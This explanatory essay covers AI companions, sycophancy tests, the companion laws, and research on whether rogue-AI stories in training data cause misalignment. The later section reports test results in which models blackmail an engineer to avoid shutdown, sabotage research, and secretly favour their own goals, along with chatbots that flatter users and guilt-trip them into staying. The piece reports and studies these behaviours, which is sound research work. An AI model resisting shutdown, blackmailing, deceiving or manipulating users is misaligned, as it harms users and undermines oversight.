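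That estimate is uncertain because even an accurate detector produces many false positives when it looks for something rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are too attached. A detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 1,000 false positives. It could also miss people who depend heavily on ChatGPT but never say so. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

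For the new test, an AI grader checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. The company built the test from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Later system cards changed the method:

| Model | What OpenAI measured | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | No reported test | No score |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Replies in difficult conversations | 97.6%, up from 50.7% for the August 2025 version |
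| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Replies in difficult conversations, plus early data from real use | 94.5% in the difficult conversations, down from 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Every reply in long simulated conversations | 96.1%, down from 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Replies to users under 18 | 92.1%, down from 93.7% |

The October figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August version scored low partly because of how the company chose the conversations. The test also changed quickly, and the same August version scores 68.8 per cent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), so scores are comparable only within a single card.

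Clinicians found a smaller improvement than readers might expect from the automatic scores. They judged that the October model gave 42 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Across the sensitive topics OpenAI studied, the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers.

OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who would rather talk to AI than to people. According to the reply, the model is there to add to the good things people provide, "not replace them". This is followed by a question about what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, but here it also encourages the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

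The test was now standard, but a lower score did not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational, even though the model's failure rate in the difficult conversations had risen from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Early data from real use also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. The model still did better than the August version, and the company promised to investigate. The decision was defensible, but it involved the same kind of trade-off between an appealing personality and safety that had gone wrong in April.

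The simulated conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) are an improvement because the simulated user responds to the model and problems can build up over a long exchange. OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 Sol's emotional reliance score largely comparable to its predecessor's, and saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users. OpenAI also trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

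OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better score on emotional reliance for users under 18 and states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. These tests grade what the model says, so they cannot show whether a person who talks to it every evening for a year ends up lonelier, which could happen without the model breaking a rule in any conversation.

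### User approval, commercial pressure and the delay

Training on user approval is the best explanation for ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. OpenAI identified this plausible mechanism, which has nothing to do with *Her*. The company was changing ChatGPT's general behaviour, and people could rate a flattering answer highly without hearing a voice. A chatbot that spoke like HAL would probably have become flattering too if its users had rewarded it for agreeing with them.

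But approval training does not explain why OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts. Commercial pressure may explain that better, since people who like a product are more likely to keep using it and pay for it. It would also help explain why OpenAI looked for an engaging voice and brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, because OpenAI has described the release as a misjudgement of its test results, not as a business decision. The two explanations also overlap, because a company has a commercial reason to train on approval, though it might also do so because a thumbs-down often means an answer was wrong.

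Neither explanation fully accounts for the time it took to add the test. Emotional reliance is hard to define, and OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for its work on sensitive conversations before it announced the change. Outside pressure had also grown by then, since the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company that August. The film probably did not cause the delay, because anyone who used *Her* as a model for a product had already seen its story of a man who becomes dependent on an AI. OpenAI's staff also wrote about that danger before most users had tried the new voice.

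## Companion apps and the laws written for them

Some people have used ChatGPT as a companion, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. Replika, Character.AI and xAI's Ani openly offer companionship, and fiction's influence on them is easier to trace. Lawmakers in the United States and China have since written rules for such products, which required them to decide what counts as a companion and which dangers to prevent.

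### Where the products came from

Replika grew out of a chatbot that imitated Roman Mazurenko, a technology entrepreneur. He died in late 2015 after a hit-and-run driver struck him, according to the introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda*. Eugenia Kuyda, his closest friend, was running a startup whose messaging app, Luka, used AI to imitate human conversation. She gathered his old text messages, left out those that felt too personal and fed the rest into a neural network, according to The Week's *Her best friend died. So she rebuilt him*. Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead* says that the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back" inspired her.

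Kuyda's own remarks are more ambivalent. She told The Verge in 2016 that she had seen the episode after Mazurenko's death. She thought memorial chatbots were "definitely the future" but asked, "is it really what's beneficial for us?" She wondered whether having one was like keeping a dead person in the attic, where Martha, the bereaved woman in the episode, ends up putting her copy. So Kuyda had noticed the danger in the story as well as the appeal. The episode may have given her the idea, or only a way to talk about it, since she already had the software, the messages and a reason to use them.

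Replika, which her company released in 2017, departed from the story because it did not imitate a dead person. Mazurenko's friends had used the memorial chatbot mostly to tell it things, and the new app gave each user an artificial friend to confide in.

Two former Google engineers opened Character.AI to the public in 2022. Its users write characters for each other to talk to, and many of these come from television, anime and games. A fan may be attached to a character before first talking to it.

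In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime character, to its Grok app, at first for paying subscribers. Talking to her raises an affection score, which unlocks more intimate behaviour. Fans noticed that she looks like Misa Amane from the manga *Death Note*, but the resemblance is weak evidence of where her design came from. There is better evidence for her male counterpart, because Musk wrote that week that the character's personality drew on Edward Cullen from *Twilight* and Christian Grey from *Fifty Shades of Grey*. For this companion, xAI borrowed from romance novels rather than from stories about AI.

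### Lost companions and alleged deaths

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, which it had sold as part of a subscription. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users wrote that their companions had turned cold or become someone else. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that users who thought their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and value the new version less. Luka restored the feature in March for existing customers.

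The episode is better evidence of cause than most research on companions, because the company changed the product for everyone at once. The loneliness that led people to Replika could not explain a burst of grief in one week. But as with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the users' grief does not show that having a companion had harmed them.

The most serious allegations concern deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued that October. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided what had caused the deaths.

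A coalition of 42 attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies demanding better safeguards (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*). The letter refers to at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

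Chat logs can show that a chatbot encouraged suicide or ignored a plain warning, and the company may be at fault for that. But we can't tell from the logs what the person would have done without the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, some of them already in crisis, so some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect.

### What the studies can and cannot show

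The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both the loneliness and the AI use.

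About 93 per cent of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7 per cent had used AI as a companion, they would make up less than a quarter of the 33 per cent who did. So at least three-quarters of the companion users had a strong in-person friendship, and at most a minority fit the picture of a companion user with no close friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation topic, so they could test whether the format or topic caused different outcomes. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. This headline result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to spend. The study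 also could not show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one, because nobody was assigned to go without.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closer to testing companionship itself. In trials with more than 3,500 people, the researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

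Other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both results can be true, since a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Neither set of experiments followed people for years, and most participants had not sought out a companion. People who do seek one out may well respond differently.

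### How the laws define a companion

| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 | China, interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| What counts | AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions | AI that simulates a sustained human relationship through personalised conversation | AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction |
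| Main exemptions | Customer service and internal business bots; restricted game characters; some voice-controlled devices | Customer service and internal business tools; systems used mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Customer service, question answering, work, education and research without continuing emotional interaction |
| Duties to all users | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Disclose the AI at the start and every three hours; detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services | Disclose the AI; do not induce dependence; warn dependent users; remind users of the time every two hours; intervene in crises |
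| Extra duties to minors | Break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | None in this law | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; a minor mode |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators can suspend services and fine up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

California's law was stronger in earlier drafts. One version, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, required outside audits with a public summary. Another would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed both requirements. The final law, California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025), mostly covers disclosure, suicide and children, although it also lets injured users sue without waiting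 for a regulator.

New York's law is shorter. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York Senate, 2025) makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal statements. The state's attorney general enforces it (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

The United States has no national law on AI companions. Senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban them for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess and limit harm from companion chatbots, especially to children. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they imposed no safety duties and created no exemptions. Nearly a year later,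 the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

China's measures go furthest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists bans on excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence and damaging their real relationships. Providers may not make replacing human contact a design goal, and must file a safety assessment before launch. The maximum fine equals two days of New York's maximum daily penalty, so the threat of suspending a service probably matters much more to a large company than the fine.

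The measures immediately led ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, to shut down personas that users had built, with ten days' notice. Just Security describes people mourning personas that spoke in the voices of dead relatives, and parents who were relieved. The rule against emotional dependence caused the same kind of loss as Replika's update. The measures require companies to give notice before closing a service, where they can, but do not specify how much.

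### General assistants

These laws do not depend on what a company calls its product. Lawyers at Bass, Berry & Sims say that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether California's law covers it, unless an exemption applies. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can meet social needs and remember earlier conversations, so the law probably covers it. But in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products, partly because people can disagree about when an interaction is "sustained".

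Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads New York's definition as covering chatbots that act as companions even if nobody designed them to. But the law, as quoted by EACCNY, exempts systems used "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. If most people use a general assistant for homework and emails, its maker can argue that the exemption covers all users, including the few who talk to it every night.

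The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether China's draft covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text added a list of exclusions. Companies responded by removing custom personas and leaving their general assistants unchanged. But Just Security points out that a writing assistant can also become a confidant.

### Dependent adults

Both American laws do little for an adult who is isolated and dependent but not suicidal, beyond requiring that users be told the companion is an AI. Telling them may not help much, because Replika's users knew they were talking to software and grieved anyway. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, comparing the Chinese and American rules, describes the American approach as one that lets users decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide.

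China's ban on inducing dependence protects adults of all ages, and providers must warn anyone who shows signs of dependence. But the required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. The measures also give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a recently widowed 40-year-old doesn't qualify for it. In a critique of the final measures, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin say the rules rely on a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose considering people's mental condition as well.

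The December 2025 draft would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, which is close to the plot of "Be Right Back". The final version dropped the ban. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, it instead encourages companies to expand into companionship for the elderly, with safety warnings and help for users. More than half of China's 323 million people aged 60 and over live without their children, so the government has reason to want such products as well as restrict them.

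### Intimate data and paid affection

People tell companions about their health, marriages and fears, but neither American companion law limits what a company may do with those conversations. China's law, by contrast, lets users copy or delete their chat histories. Companies generally need consent to share those histories, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. Privacy laws that don't mention companions can address the same harm. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, partly because the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data.

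None of the three laws forbids a company to charge for affection. China's law does ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and it lets parents limit what a child spends. It also prohibits companions from keeping people talking when they ask to leave, which is a known practice. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered more than a third of them with tactics such as making the user feel guilty. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer.

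Oregon and Washington will restrict some of these methods from January 2027, but only for users who are minors. Their laws cover reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user is abandoning it. An affection score like Ani's might count as a reward loop.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits provide a check on these gaps, because state attorneys general have to find a law that covers the harm they allege. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October: Iowa, Nebraska, Kansas, Idaho, Montana, Arkansas, West Virginia and Arizona. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. The eight relied on consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, and Florida also claimed public nuisance.

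The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers all four of the areas where the companion laws are weak or silent:

- **General assistants:** it says that ChatGPT takes the place of human relationships as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner".
- **Dependent adults:** it describes Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had flattered him in 91 per cent of its messages.
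- **Intimate data:** it alleges that ChatGPT prompts people for details of their health, finances and relationships, and that a memory feature, on by default, uses such details to simulate a personal connection.
- **Paid features:** it alleges that attachment leads people to buy more expensive subscriptions, and that ChatGPT told Brooks to upgrade so that he could develop his theory.

Some of the complaint's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The complaint states that about half of users have turned to AI for psychological support in the past year, but the survey it cites questioned people who had ongoing mental health conditions and already used chatbots, so the figure does not apply to users in general. Brooks's experience is also closer to delusion than to companionship. His own suit, Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), says he had no previous mental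 illness and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic.

The October suits accuse ChatGPT of fostering emotional dependence, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). They also allege dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and hacking by rogue models. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average shows little about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be dependent. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

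No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the states win, they will have used general consumer law to address harms that the companion laws mostly leave out, though only after people were hurt. The deception claims also depend on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that honestly warned its customers about attachment might defeat such claims and still sell a product that encourages it.

### Why lawmakers concentrated on children and suicide

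"Be Right Back" is unlikely to have caused the gaps in these laws, because the episode contains nearly everything they leave out. Martha is an adult who comes to depend on a copy of her partner. She gives the service his private messages to make the copy more convincing, and the copy tells her about a more expensive version with a body. A legislator working from the story would have written about adult users, private data and paid upgrades before writing about children.

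The lawsuits explain the American laws better. According to Just Security, the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, has shaped how American lawmakers see the problem. That month, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies, including the makers of Replika and Grok, about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). When a child dies, legislators can point to a victim and impose a clear duty, such as referral to a crisis line. Dependence is much harder to define, since the same nightly conversation may comfort one adult and isolate another. American legislators are also generally more willing to restrict what companies offer children than what adults choose for themselves.

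## Rogue-AI stories as training data

In the cases so far, a story had to influence a person before it could affect a machine. Stories can affect language models more directly, because companies train them on text that includes novels, film scripts and arguments about both. If much of that text shows AI systems deceiving people and resisting shutdown, a model may learn to expect an AI to behave that way. It might then do the same when a company tells it that it is an AI.

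Alex Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, argued under his pen name in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect, and AI companies to act quickly if it turned out to be strong.

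### How a description could become behaviour

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. To predict a story well, it has to learn how different kinds of character behave. Anthropic describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate characters, and later training as refining one of them, the helpful assistant. In situations that later training did not cover, the model may fall back on what it learned about AI in general.

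A small experiment described in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* shows how descriptions of an AI in training data could shape a model's behavior, even without any villains. Researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on a small set of examples. Some stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and others that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two statements and answered in German.

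Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. During training, an early version of Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in a comment on TurnTrout's post, the model even mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from the fictional scenario in those experiments. Such a specific detail makes the persona's source easy to trace, though that source was safety research rather than a novel or film.

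The evidence on fiction is less clear. Turner cited an analysis that estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's answer about preferring to stay switched on. The top result was a script featuring HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen, another commenter, pointed out that the second was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing stories about HAL from the training data might not make much difference.

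Other readers objected that a capable enough system would discover deception for itself. This resembles the argument for instrumental convergence, which does not depend on what a model has read. Turner replied that he was concerned that text saying AI deceives people might make a model more likely to do it, and that he was not trying to keep models ignorant of deception.

Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". He had noticed that many kinds of misbehaviour in real models closely match what researchers had predicted online. The researchers may simply have been right, they may look only for the behaviour they expect, or their predictions may have helped to cause it. Telling these explanations apart requires training similar models on different text.

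### Four models with different reading

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled study of this kind. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models have. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

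The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect spread.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Matched questions after later training |
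|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Positive text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Negative text added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

The last row comes from a follow-up experiment. The last column shows the results after the models had learned to follow instructions and respond safely, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

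Positive text had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The effect of negative text is harder to interpret. A model that guessed would pick the misaligned action about half the time, so a rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model had become worse at telling the actions apart rather than more inclined to misaligned ones. The rate did not rise on the held-out questions. The version that got the negative text at the end is better evidence that such text can do harm, because it chose the misaligned action much more often than chance.

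After the later training, the model trained on negative text throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. The benefit disappeared when they added the negative text late. Science fiction is normally scattered through pretraining, which is closer to the case where the negative text did no lasting harm. But removing the web's ordinary discussion of AI still lowered the final rate from 34 to 28 per cent.

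The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the researchers had the resources for only one training run per model. They also measured which action a model picked from a list, not what it would do with real tools. Positive text did not make the models robust to harmful fine-tuning. All four became more broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical or financial advice.

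### The blackmail test

Anthropic took up the subject because of a failure in its own models. In 2025 it published tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known test, a model reading a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of its later research.

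The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three explanations for such behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by mistake. The model might have learned it from training meant to improve its abilities. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving the model to behave as it had learned to in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats, but in the test the model acted on its own with tools. Better safety examples and new documents that changed the model's expectations about AI each reduced the misbehaviour. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. If Anthropic's rewards had caused the problem, more training with them should have made it worse.

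In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character, and that under another name the model drew on broader ideas about AI. The test does not show where the model got those ideas.

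To change the model's expectations, the researchers trained it on AI-written stories in which an AI behaves well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories depicted ordinary difficult conversations, and they were not about blackmail. The narration described the character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. In a smaller experiment, stories alone also reduced misbehaviour. The researchers are not sure why, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

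Besides stories, the researchers tried training Claude on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to almost zero. Training on about ten times as much text showing an AI simply doing the right thing in dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Adding the AI's ethical reasoning to such examples lowered it to about 3 per cent. Including the reasons for an action therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the text was fiction.

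Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence than the experiments, which used models pretrained before the company published the test. Newer models may have read about the test, and they may also notice that they are being tested. Transformer reports that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4 inferred it less than 10 per cent of the time.

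### What Anthropic said and what the headlines said

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". This was an informed guess that none of their experiments tested. The public summary traces the blackmail to pretraining but does not name science fiction as the source. Futurism reports that Anthropic said on X that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description could include news articles and safety research as well as novels.

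The press was more definite. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), omits the words "most likely", which the article quotes. Euronews ran *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), and The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do."

Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large. That is a fair criticism of the post on X, which places the source of the problem outside the company and says only that later training had not made it better or worse. It is a less fair criticism of the technical account, which attributes the blackmail largely to gaps in Anthropic's own safety training.

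### Separating fiction from everything else

Neither Tice's experiments nor Anthropic's can show how much rogue-AI fiction contributed. Tice and colleagues' filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, AI safety organisations or large language models. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. The filter even caught a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics. The documents the researchers added included science fiction and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters.

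Anthropic added stories about well-behaved AIs without removing those about rogue ones. The added stories could have helped whatever caused the problem, so the fall to 19 per cent is not evidence that fiction was to blame. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training otherwise identical models after removing only fiction from one model's data, only news from another's and only safety research from a third's.

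Tice and colleagues tested positive fiction separately. They rewrote out-of-copyright books to include a friendly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest that stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a question about being shut down. The documents about high-stakes decisions also closely resembled the test questions. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models were more capable, or because it had the stories written to match its constitution.

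*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of fiction alone, though its stories contain no AI characters. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In another experiment, stories hinted only through body language that a character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. A model trained on stories about characters who liked it chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 66 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a model trained on stories about characters who disliked it.

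Models also learned more from characters who resembled them. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal habits, the model used the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. If the same is true of AI characters, HAL could be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is polite and useful for much of its film.

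These experiments show that stories can change how a model treats its users, even when fewer than 2 per cent of the stories contain the behaviour. But the stories were short and formulaic, and they came after the rest of the models' training. A novel that makes up a tiny part of a pretraining collection probably has much less effect.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

If fiction teaches models bad behaviour, companies need to know whether better documents can reliably correct it. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which this kind of correction fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing whatever is most profitable. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words)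 of text about the charter.

Next they fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones that put profit first, that figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

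The documents were also a poor substitute for worked examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the charter itself. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The documents made much less difference when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples.

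Anthropic found that its improvements did survive reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as its documents. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when some of the later training pushes the other way, as it might if a company accidentally rewards cheating. They also say that AI companies may use better methods than those the researchers could reproduce from public information.

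The same weakness could limit the harm from rogue-AI stories. A model that had read documents favouring profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent after a similar 2 per cent change in favour of the charter. If a few contrary examples can weaken a bad motive as well as a good one, careful safety training may override much of what a model learned from fiction. This is only an analogy, since the experiment had no stories about AI and its invented world lacked the associations that decades of films have given robots.

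### Writing better characters

Anthropic says it has applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Others have also started producing stories about well-behaved AI. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of such stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments, and Transformer reports that one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house".

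Companies could instead remove rogue-AI stories from their training data, or label them as bad examples. Tice and colleagues found that, after later training, removing AI text had little benefit for models that had also read positive documents. Removal also deprives a model of useful knowledge, including knowledge it might need to help with safety research. Few people in this debate want authors to stop writing about dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, argues that one more story has very little influence among the thousands that already exist, and that companies should clean their data if the effect turns out to be serious. Turner also says pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

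Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to read, uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. Unlike Google DeepMind's list of rules for robots, the constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. This fits the later finding that reasons work better than examples alone. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

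The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution also calls sophisticated models "a genuinely novel kind of entity" and says Claude should not see itself as a science-fiction android or a digital human. Claude therefore need not behave as fictional AIs do.

Few other cases have such a clear record of fiction affecting a lab's decision. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that they generated their stories to counter expectations that the model had probably learned from science fiction. This belief influenced how Anthropic trains its models, and would have done so even if it was wrong. However, the training did not fully establish the new character. The trained models still gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

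## Whether uprising stories crowd out attention to other harms

Many critics of AI companies worry less about what models learn from stories of machine revolt than about what those stories lead people to overlook. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a milder case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance.

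Crowding out could happen among the public, researchers or regulators, and evidence about one group does not settle the question for the others. People can worry about several harms at once, but researchers have limited time and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Most of the evidence concerns news and arguments about existential risk rather than films or novels, so even a clear case of distraction would not show how much fiction contributed to it.

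### What the public worries about

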